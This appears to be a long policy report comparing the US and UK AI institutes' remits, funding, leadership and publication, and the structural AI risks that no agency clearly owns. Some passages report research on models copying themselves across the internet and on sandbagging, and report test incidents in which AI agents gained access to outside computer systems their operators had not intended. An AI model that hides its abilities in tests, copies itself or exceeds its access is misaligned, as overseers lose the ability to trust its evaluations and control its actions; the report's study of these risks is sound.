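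By early December the bill does not appear to have reached the House floor. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also worked on a larger measure that would put the institute into law, override many state AI laws and monitor AI's effects on workers. In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was pressing for the committee to take up their FRONTIER Act in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed lapses. Until Congress puts the institute into law, it exists by departmental decision.

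### Money and the cost of a long task list

Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which the Associated Press put at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and the appropriations committees decide each year how much to provide.

Obernolte himself called the figure "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, arguing that the institute would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. He then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on hiring. The draft allows special salaries for 15 specialists, which the government needs because AI companies pay far more than the civil service. Babin supported a higher budget and promised to find the right number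 later.

No member of the committee opposed the institute, but it still did not get the money. A narrow remit may have helped it avoid opposition, but legislators who agree that a small office is useful can easily leave it small. The institute's list of duties had also become fairly long. It was to test every leading model for several kinds of threat, follow foreign AI and advise on standards, with a budget less than half that of the OTA in 1995, before adjusting for inflation.

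### Two directors between April and July

In April 2026 the institute hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic, as its director. The White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Earlier that year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

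Burns was dismissed before he could publish a finding or choose a subject, so the institute's remit can't explain his dismissal. The perception that harmed him was about a former employer. This is a serious problem for an AI security body, because most people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked for the few companies that build them, and a government may be in a dispute with any of those companies at a given time.

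Chris Fall resigned about three months after taking over. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the confirmation of his resignation to 20 July. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. An acting head with another full-time job has less time to argue with the White House, and less reason to do so for a unit that someone else may soon run.

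The institute has also lost other staff, though it is unclear how many. In May, NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations, as the NIST AI Consortium. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists the consortium's new concerns as measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI.

### The June 2026 order and the end of the model reports

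Until the summer of 2026 the institute published some of its evaluations, including two of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and on 1 May 2026. Later in May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The instruction followed growing worry that criminals or terrorists could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The institute would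 keep testing models for other agencies.

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) created a classified evaluation process alongside the institute's own. The text does not show that the institute's evaluations were moved into the classified process, since it does not mention the institute or forbid anyone to publish.

| | The institute's evaluations | The process under the June 2026 order |
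|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks, and adversaries' AI | Advanced cyber abilities |
| In charge | The institute, inside NIST | Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Access to models | Voluntary, before and after release | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before developers give models to other trusted partners |
| Results | Unclassified, with some public until June 2026 | Classified, for developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

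Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count. The commerce secretary is not among the officials whom the director must consult on that decision, and has a say, through NIST, only on the design of the process as a whole. That role was a late addition, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compared the signed order with a draft from May.

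The new process does not cover biological and chemical testing, so the order is no reason to stop reports on those subjects. The halt came from officials' instructions, which went further than the order's text. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the institute's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public reporting. Neither secrecy for the companies nor openness to the public had been promised, so the institute published when its superiors allowed it.

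Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned work the institute was already doing to a new group. The research service also found the division of roles unclear and noted that the order came with no new money. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to work with industry on securing advanced AI, which could include joint testing.

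In 2025 security testing looked like the kind of unclaimed task that Wilson recommended to agency heads. By June 2026 it had become important enough for much larger agencies to want it. The NSA would have had no reason to compete with the institute over measuring AI's effect on wages. The security remit moved the institute away from partisan quarrels but into a field where it is the weakest body, with no statute of its own, no permanent director and a budget that is tiny compared with a large agency's.

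Secrecy has a real justification, because a public report that one model is unusually good at breaking into computers helps attackers choose which model to use. But the institute's reports on DeepSeek suggest that officials could have withheld that kind of detail and released the rest.

In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), dated 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the institute. He also argued that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The Associated Press reported that by August Congress was asking why the reports had stopped.

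Budd's letter makes it harder to explain the halt as punishment for unwelcome findings. The administration suppressed reports that its own party liked, and Lutnick had assigned the institute their subject, the weakness of Chinese AI. Rivalry and a preference for secrecy explain the events better than partisan perception does.

The pause was supposed to last while officials carried out the order, and the main deadline was 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House announced it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the testing framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement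 with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office has since declined to hand over key documents. In November, three months after the stated reason for the pause had expired, the institute still had not resumed its reports on models.

The institute still publishes guidance on methods, which developers and outside researchers can use. It is taking comments on its uplift draft until 22 February 2027.

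### The third name and the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to a White House fact sheet. By the next day NIST had retitled its general page on AI, first published in 2017, *Super intelligence*. The institute took its third name soon afterwards. Its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's 2025 wording with "SI" in place of "AI", including the phrase about industry's point of contact, so the change signals no new remit. Obernolte's bill, if passed as written, would give the institute a fourth name.

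Changes in the White House that autumn mattered more. On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). When the Associated Press asked the White House about the institute for its November story on the informal reporting line, the White House described the Force and a study of AI risks by the president's science advisers, but did not answer the specific questions.

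The story rests on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics told the agency that the institute might soften or bury its findings to please the technology industry. The reporting line puts those findings at risk, but so far it is not proof that anyone has changed them. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one because it leaves no written instruction for a congressional committee to request. Since the results are also unpublished, outsiders could not tell an honest evaluation from an altered one.

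Some people welcome the closeness, arguing reasonably that it could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The office that the Commerce Department renamed in 2025 had little influence over decisions on AI. The sponsors of the House bill also wanted it closer to the centre of government. Their draft would give the director a seat in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. A private finding that stops a dangerous release may do more good than a public report that nobody in government reads. And if the Force coordinates AI policy, a body that doesn't work closely with it may lose the work to the NSA.

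The bill would let a director take an unwelcome result to the president's advisers without going through superiors at Commerce. Under the informal arrangement that the former officials described, the institute responds to requests from the White House and has no permanent director who could refuse them.

Closeness to one president also carries a risk under the next president, or even the next Congress. Unusually, the institute has support from both parties, partly because Democrats created it and Republicans kept it. If Democrats come to see it as an arm of the Trump White House, it could gain the partisan reputation that its narrow remit was supposed to prevent, even without studying divisive subjects. Democrats control both chambers from January 2027 and will then vote on the institute's funding.

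The narrow remit probably helped the institute through 2025. The administration was dismantling work on misinformation and discrimination at the time, and an office that covered those subjects would have been an obvious target. Industry support is another possible explanation, and the two are hard to separate. OpenAI called for a stronger institute in June 2026, and companies had good reason to favor a voluntary tester with no power to regulate them. Either way, the protection covered only the institute's subject. The officials who removed its director and stopped its reports accepted testing AI for threats, but they wanted to decide who did the testing and who saw the results. No choice of subject could have prevented that.

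Three developments would suggest that the optimists are right. If Congress votes well over $10 million for the institute in 2027 with White House support, closeness to the administration will have brought some benefit. A permanent director who stays for a year would be another good sign. The strongest evidence would be a public report on an American model that a White House ally would have preferred to keep private.

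## The UK AI institute after its change of name in 2025

Ministers took "safety" out of the name of Britain's AI institute four months before Howard Lutnick confined the American one to security. The British announcement sounded just as narrow, but the institute went on to study much more than security, and that same year it set up a new team to study AI's effects on society.

### What ministers announced

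Ministers explained the change on 14 February 2025 in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and study how abusers use AI to make sexual images of children.

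Fifteen months earlier, ministers had promised that the institute would study every risk from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the loss of human control. Yet its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had also worked on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on both. Meyer was right that the remit had been broader than security, but most of the effort probably did go where Hogarth said, since even the think tank ITIF, which disliked the announcement, agreed that the institute had worked mainly on extreme risks.

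Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". That is consistent with excluding bias only if the institute had done very little work on it. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias and had received no reply when his article appeared. Kyle's letter to Parliament ten days later named two programmes in his own department.

### What the research agenda kept and dropped

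The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, lists six risk domains. Four of them are cyber misuse, criminal misuse, dual-use science (research that can cure or kill) and autonomous systems. The other two are much harder to call security in the usual sense:

- Human Influence covers how AI systems persuade, deceive or manipulate people, including the one-sided emotional bonds that users form with chatbots.
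- Societal Resilience covers the risks that emerge as people use advanced AI widely in the economy and public life. The agenda labels it "a new research activity for 2025".

The institute's agenda still included work on AI that escapes control, although Meyer had thought that the institute no longer seemed to be working on this. Its autonomous systems team had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and planned to study sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

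| Subject | In the institute's 2023 plans | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | Yes | Kept |
| Fraud and other crime | Partly, as cyber-crime | Expanded, with a team of its own |
| Loss of control | Yes | Kept |
| Manipulation | Yes | Kept, as Human Influence |
| Democracy and trust | Yes | No domain of its own, though studies of persuasion touch on it |
| Privacy | Yes | Left mostly to outside researchers with grants |
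| Bias | Yes | Dropped |
| Labour market | Not among the early test areas | Added, as a threat to economic stability |

Bias is therefore the one subject the institute clearly gave up. Dropping freedom of speech as a subject was a smaller loss, because the four test areas of 2023 had not included it. The institute also kept some work on misinformation, mostly by funding others to do it.

The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 300 teams applied for the institute's systemic safety grants. Outside reviewers and an expert panel assessed the applications, and the institute chose 20 projects. Each could receive up to £200,000, so the grants came to at most £4 million. One project develops training on AI risks for union members, another examines how automation affects operators' skills, and a third studies AI models that can work out where someone took a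 photograph. None of the 20 titles mentions bias or discrimination, although the institute had once invited applications on bias.

The security framing also affected how researchers described the subjects that remained. The grant to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, funds a study of disinformation "during security incidents" and the public disorder it might cause. The agenda mentions the labour market because changes in it might threaten "economic stability". If AI halved translators' pay but the wider economy was unaffected, the AI Security Institute could reasonably decide that this was outside its remit.

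### Studies of chatbots, agents and persuasion

The Societal Resilience Team chooses risks that current or near-term AI could cause, that would do serious harm, and that it can realistically track. In the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, it named four priorities:

- critical overreliance, such as operators of energy grids who depend too heavily on AI;
- emotional dependence on AI companions;
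- fraud and crime;
- instability in financial markets where AI agents trade with one another.

The team also wants to monitor the labour market, the information ecosystem, and the use of AI in schools, hospitals and courts, but these come after the four priorities. Its methods include interviews, usage experiments and data scraping, which are closer to social science than to testing models for dangerous abilities.

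The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 examined emotional dependence through a survey of about 2,000 British adults. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, about 8 per cent did so every week, and 4 per cent, or only about 80 people, did so every day. The survey measured use rather than harm, so its total would include both a widower who chats to a voice assistant in the evening and a teenager who has stopped seeing friends. But before the survey, the government had little idea how common the habit was, and it could not have learned this by testing models' abilities.

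In March 2026 the institute published a study of about 177,000 tools for AI agents. These tools are programs that let a model do things such as read a database, edit a file or send an email. The researchers collected them from public repositories that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They sorted the tools by whether they read information, help with reasoning or take action, and used download figures to estimate how much people used each kind. Over 16 months, the estimated share of use for tools that take action rose from 27 to 65 per cent. Most of the tools were for software development, but some could make payments, which is relevant to the team's concern about financial markets. The method misses private tools inside companies, and a download does not prove that anyone used the tool. Even so, it can track the spread of AI through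 the economy cheaply and without a company's permission.

The AI Security Institute's research on persuasion came closest to politics. Its website prominently features a study in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The researchers measured how much people's opinions changed and checked the models' factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

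That study measured political persuasion and judged which claims were false, the two activities closest to the work of the closed American misinformation offices. British politicians do not seem to have attacked the institute for it, so the subject alone is not enough to provoke an attack everywhere. But the researchers judged what AI models had written in an experiment, and did not report any citizen's posts to a platform. Britain had also not had the long party quarrel over "censorship" that preceded the American closures, so the same study might have been attacked in Washington.

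### Existence, money and staff

Like its American counterpart, the institute exists by executive decision. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until 22 July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, split that department's functions among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in his own office to lead policy. The institute moved closer to the prime minister, whereas many small bodies disappear when a government abolishes the department above them.

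The Associated Press put the American institute's $10 million for 2026 at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In October 2026 ministers promised the British institute an extra £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is 16 times what Congress gave the American institute for the year, though the money may have to last several years. The government justified its package of AI spending by citing "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", which supports the claim that a focus on security attracts funding, at least in Britain. The institute's managers and ministers will decide how much of the money reaches the people who study loneliness and jobs.

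Staffing has been steadier than at the American institute, which lost one director four days after he started and another after about three months. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with bringing leading technical experts into government even though it pays less than companies do. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, did step back at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cites personal circumstances and names her the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

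Leung helped to run the institute, which tests AI, and had also been AI adviser to the prime minister, who decides what to do about the results. This gave the institute influence that the American one lacked, but it also makes it hard to regard the institute as independent of the government.

### Findings and publication in the autumn of 2026

Two events in late 2026 give some indication of whether the institute is free to reach and publish its own findings. During the summer, AI agents in tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute did things their operators had not intended, such as gaining access to outside computer systems. The AI minister told Parliament that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated its own incident and published the results (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Reporting such a failure is embarrassing for a safety tester, but the institute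 might not have been able to keep it quiet because outside organisations were affected.

On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham. He read parts of it aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of House of Commons committees. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

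Burnham had the letter published that afternoon. In Washington, officials had stopped the American institute's reports on models in June and still had not let them resume. But the British letter also helped Burnham, because it gave him a reason to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, as he had already promised. The incident report is better evidence of independence, because nobody in government stood to gain from it.

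The institute also publishes results that name particular models. In one comparison, it found that the leading models with downloadable weights, two of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. It publishes less in other areas. Its research agenda omits all detail on dual-use science, and the institute acknowledges there that it can't reveal the full scope of its methods.

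Of the five parts of survival, the institute is strong on money, staff and publication, at least for now. Its control over its findings has not faced a hard test. Its existence is politically secure but has weak legal protection.

### Protection that depends on ministers

Comparison with the United States suggests that the new name may have helped protect the institute's broader work. A minister can defend a study of AI companions by saying that manipulation is a security risk, and the word "resilience" makes research on society sound like civil defence. The institute could also add the labour market to its interests without anyone announcing a wider remit.

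The institute had already survived a change of governing party before its name changed. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, and Labour, which won the election of July 2024, kept it as the Safety Institute for seven months before renaming it. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, told the Liaison Committee that Sunak deserved credit for creating "a global asset". Support from both main parties explains the institute's survival at least as well as the word "security" does. Lewis's figures, which show that American agencies are at greater risk under a president from the other party, come from a more divided system.

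The new name may have mattered more to the Americans than to British voters. Meyer saw it as part of an effort to align with President Trump, and most of the leading models that the institute tests are American. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), an announcement of 12 October, reported that the institute was evaluating the latest models after work with "leading AI developers and the US Government". A British body that published studies of racial bias in American models might have found it harder to get that cooperation. No minister has given this as a reason for the change, so it is a guess about motives.

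Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and argue that its access to models before release has come under threat. In November 2024 Kyle had told a Financial Times conference that he would make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some independence from ministers. Neither had happened by December 2026. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while demands for regulation grow. Companies give it access partly because it does not regulate them, so a law that gave it powers over them might make them less willing to cooperate.

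Narayan has been reluctant to legislate. He told an event at Labour's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He also argued that copyright law already made it illegal to build the most advanced models in Britain, though a lawyer quoted by Breese thought this an overstatement. By 12 October he was promising to legislate "wherever necessary". The measures announced that day included possible changes to a cyber-security bill to cover AI systems that escape human oversight, and plans for responding to incidents involving AI agents. None of them would give the institute a law of its own.

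Ministers can therefore change what the institute studies without asking anyone or closing a team. Narayan's statement in September described the institute's purpose as understanding advanced AI and its risks, working with developers before release, and giving the government independent evidence. He did not mention jobs or dependence on chatbots. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham gave the institute more work in November. It would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, offer companies independent evaluation and help other countries. All of this work concerns control of the most powerful systems. If the same managers have to staff it quickly, the societal teams are an obvious source of people, and outsiders might notice only that fewer surveys appeared.

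Bias is an example of how easily this can happen. Kyle dropped the subject in a press release and pointed to two other programmes in his department. Seventeen months later the government broke up that department, and its summary of who would take over which duties mentioned neither programme.

The institute's new home also gives it a conflict of interest. The Cabinet Office now leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, and the AI Taskforce exists partly to "unlock the opportunities". On the day of the renaming, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using its assistant Claude in public services. Suppose the Societal Resilience Team found that benefits officials were accepting wrong answers from an AI system without checking them. The finding would be well within the team's remit, since overreliance is one of its four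 priorities, but it would embarrass the institute's parent department, and no law would require anyone to publish it.

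## Structural AI risks that a security remit leaves without an owner

A benefits office that accepts wrong answers from an AI system can harm people without any attacker. If thousands of offices, banks and hospitals do the same, the harm is structural, because it comes from how people have arranged their work around the technology. The British institute has a small team that could study this. The American institute has no such team, and its assigned tasks give it little reason to look into the problem.

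### How a security remit filters risks

Officials who decide what a security body should study usually look for a hostile person or a dangerous ability, a model they can test, and a severe event they want to prevent. AI help with making a biological weapon meets all three conditions because the threat is a terrorist, testers can score a model's answers about pathogens, and the event is an outbreak.

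Suppose instead that 10,000 companies stop hiring trainee accountants because an AI system does the work well. No company intends harm, and every decision is lawful. A tester would find that the system keeps accurate accounts, which counts in its favour. The damage builds gradually and appears perhaps ten years later, when the country has few experienced accountants left to check the system's work.

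*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk has to happen downstream, as AI spreads through society. An institute that tests models before release works upstream. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the British institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some risks appear only once companies and agencies are using a system, and that small gaps don't look like a problem until they accumulate. He was describing safety practices, but the same is true of jobs and public knowledge.

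Laws can also exclude risks by severity. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage. Lost wages of a billion dollars spread over five years would not count.

The filters give a small staff a list of work it can finish, and an office with $10 million a year can't study everything AI does. But the filters don't follow automatically from the word "security", since the British institute studies persuasion and emotional dependence under that name.

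### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how a series of lawful choices could end in disaster. They begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems depend on them. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US national output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments depend on taxpayers, and on soldiers, who might refuse an order.

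If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose much of this second kind of influence. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or worry about their anger. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. AI may also serve bad incentives that already exist. For example, a company that profits from addictive videos could use AI to make them more addictive.

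The losses then spread from one system to another. For example, a company that profits from replacing its staff can spend more on lobbying against limits on doing so. Some remedies only move the problem. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, fewer people are poor, but everyone relies on a government that no longer needs them.

People may eventually lose the ability to direct resources or decisions, and be unable to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people live comfortably while their share of influence shrinks, from an absolute loss, in which they struggle to afford necessities. During a relative loss, the economy could grow quickly and the usual statistics would look good.

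This process requires no attacker or sudden leap in AI ability, and it could continue even if every AI system followed its instructions and passed its security tests.

One objection is that earlier machines replaced workers too, and people found other work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that looms and calculators took over narrow tasks, while AI may replace human thinking in general. Critics can also say that voters would notice and demand limits. The reply is that a country that limits AI may fall behind those that don't. This is plausible for defence and exports, but less so for courts and schools, which countries already run in very different ways without losing power as a result.

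The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens heavily. A state's dependence on its citizens may therefore matter more for how democracy begins than for whether it lasts.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this account and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. But AI needs chip factories, power stations and paying customers, so a society that became poor or disorderly might stop improving it before the loss became permanent.

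Human influence is also hard to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents it as a number from 0 to 1 but treats the number as shorthand, because any score depends on judging which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. It calls disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of recovery. A public body could not observe that in advance, so it would have to watch for earlier, smaller changes.

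Kulveit and colleagues describe a chain of plausible mechanisms but don't estimate how likely or how fast each one is. Their argument is enough to justify measuring the early changes, which is fairly cheap. It is a weaker basis for the costly limits on AI that they also discuss, which they expect companies and countries to evade.

### Five risks and the bodies that watch parts of them

A risk has an institutional owner if a public body has the duty, money and access needed to monitor and report on it. Most structural risks from AI have several part-owners.

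| Risk | What to measure | What a security remit covers | US bodies with a piece | UK bodies with a piece | What no body clearly has a duty to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human influence over economic and political institutions | Share of major decisions that AI makes or drafts; how often people overrule it | Models that escape their operators' control | GAO, for federal agencies | National Audit Office, for central government | Add up the changes across companies, courts and politics |
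| Concentration of power | Market shares, computing power, public contracts, lobbying | Foreign influence; theft of models | Federal Trade Commission, Justice Department | Competition and Markets Authority | Study AI companies' political and market power together |
| Displacement of labour | Hiring, hours and pay by occupation, matched with AI use | UK: threats to economic stability. US: nothing | Bureau of Labor Statistics, Census Bureau | Office for National Statistics, AI Security Institute | Match AI companies' usage records with jobs and pay |
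| Dependence of public knowledge and opinion on AI | Where people get their answers; how well they manage without AI | Deliberate manipulation; in the UK, some overreliance | National Science Foundation, through grants | Ofcom (the communications regulator), AI Security Institute | Follow the same people for years |
| Failures from many interacting AI agents | Transactions between agents, shared suppliers, near misses | An agent that an attacker hijacks | Securities and Exchange Commission, for trading | Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, for finance; AI Security Institute | Investigate failures that cross industries |

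To track human influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and using the complexity of laws as a sign of whether people can still understand them. Legal complexity is a poor measure, since laws were long and obscure well before AI. It would be more useful to measure how often officials overrule an AI recommendation. If the rate falls almost to zero, either the system is excellent or the officials have stopped checking, and an auditor could re-examine a sample of cases to find out which. The GAO and the National Audit Office could do this inside government, but neither can send auditors into ordinary private companies.

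**Concentration of power.** Competition authorities have strong powers to demand information. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, without accusing them of breaking the law. But these authorities study markets. In March 2025 the British authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft's influence had not become control. That may be right under merger law, but it doesn't address how far a government could come to depend on a single AI company for defence, welfare and policy advice. Security bodies notice only part of this problem. The American institute has to track the adoption of foreign AI, so it might notice if many hospitals used a Chinese model, but it has no similar task if they all come to depend on one American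 model.

**Public knowledge and opinion.** *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal model of a person who relies on an AI adviser. It measures the loss by the person's original goals:

disempowerment now = what the person could have achieved alone at the start − what the person can now expect to achieve

Suppose a pensioner could fill in 70 per cent of benefit forms correctly without help. If she follows an AI adviser and gets only 60 per cent right, her loss is 10 points. If she gets 90 per cent right, her loss is minus 20, which is a gain. But the model also includes how well she could still do by ignoring the adviser, and this falls as she becomes more inclined to follow it. Her good results could hide that she would be unable to manage alone if the adviser became worse or started to favour its owner. Surveys of how often people use chatbots can't reveal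 this. Researchers would have to test the same people without AI every few years, and no public body in either country has a clear duty to do so.

**Interacting agents.** Testers usually examine one model at a time, but two systems that are safe on their own can produce a bad result together. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Investigators traced the crash mainly to one large automated sale and the reactions of other trading programs. American authorities later charged a trader in London, saying his fake orders had contributed. Regulators could investigate because they had trading records. If AI agents for shops, warehouses and delivery companies caused a similar failure in food supplies, investigators might find no common record.

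### Whether the other bodies have the duty, the money and the access

Ministers who narrow a security body's remit usually say that others deal with the rest. Kyle said this about bias in 2025 and named two programmes in his own department. Neither covered the five risks in the table.

The reply is most convincing for jobs. Both countries have statistical agencies with a legal duty to count workers and long experience of it, and their surveys also ask businesses whether they use AI. But the agencies can't see which tasks workers hand over to AI, while AI companies can. Since 2025, Anthropic has published summaries of how people use Claude, but the company decides what to count and when to publish. *AI workforce hub*, a US government web page, promises a research group in the Labor Department that will combine public and private data on jobs, skills and productivity, but it doesn't promise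 the group the power to demand the private data.

Labour statisticians are not safe from politics either, even when their agency's remit is narrow and technical. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day it published weak employment figures, and accused her of rigging them.

The reply is weaker for the other risks. Competition authorities have money and access, but their duty is only to markets and consumers. Ofcom must understand how people use the media and can require information from the services it regulates, but it has no general duty to study how AI affects people's knowledge. In the United States, the agency that funded much of the relevant university research cancelled many grants on misinformation. Auditors can examine the government's own use of AI, and financial regulators can examine banks and markets. Each body can report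 on its own field, but none has to report on how the fields affect one another.

### What the House draft would have measured

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act that would have provided more money and clearer duties for work on labour issues. Trahan presented it as an answer to threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce" (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

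*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would put a research hub in the Labor Department to analyse AI's effects on workers. The Census Bureau would publish figures on how workers move between occupations, covering at least 15 occupations that AI affects. Both agencies would improve their survey questions about AI. Experts who disagree about AI's effects would have to examine the Bureau of Labor Statistics' assumptions at a workshop. Much of this resembles the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (Office of Sen. Hassan), a Senate bill from December 2025.

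The Labor Department would also forecast employment in at least 15 occupations over two, four and eight years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, each forecast would give a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile of likely outcomes, and the department would keep a public record of its accuracy. That record would make it harder to accuse the department of hiding its errors.

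The draft's provisions on funding and access are weaker than the duties it sets. Its part on labour data authorises $25 million in total over five years, while the security center would get $100 million a year for three years. The hub would get no new money and would have to use existing funds for training and employment research. It would lapse after four years, before anyone could check the first eight-year forecasts.

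| | Catastrophic risk | Effects on work |
|---|---|---|
| Information from companies | Compulsory reports and audits for large developers | Voluntary sharing of anonymised data |
| New money | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | $25 million over 2026–2030 |
| Use of the information | Auditors may refer violations for enforcement | Statistics only |

The draft forbids using the voluntary data for regulatory enforcement or antitrust action. If the data showed that a whole occupation depended on one company's model, competition authorities couldn't use them in a case against it. The ban makes sense because companies would share little without it, and statistical agencies commonly make similar promises. But it would prevent one body with partial responsibility for a structural risk from giving evidence to another.

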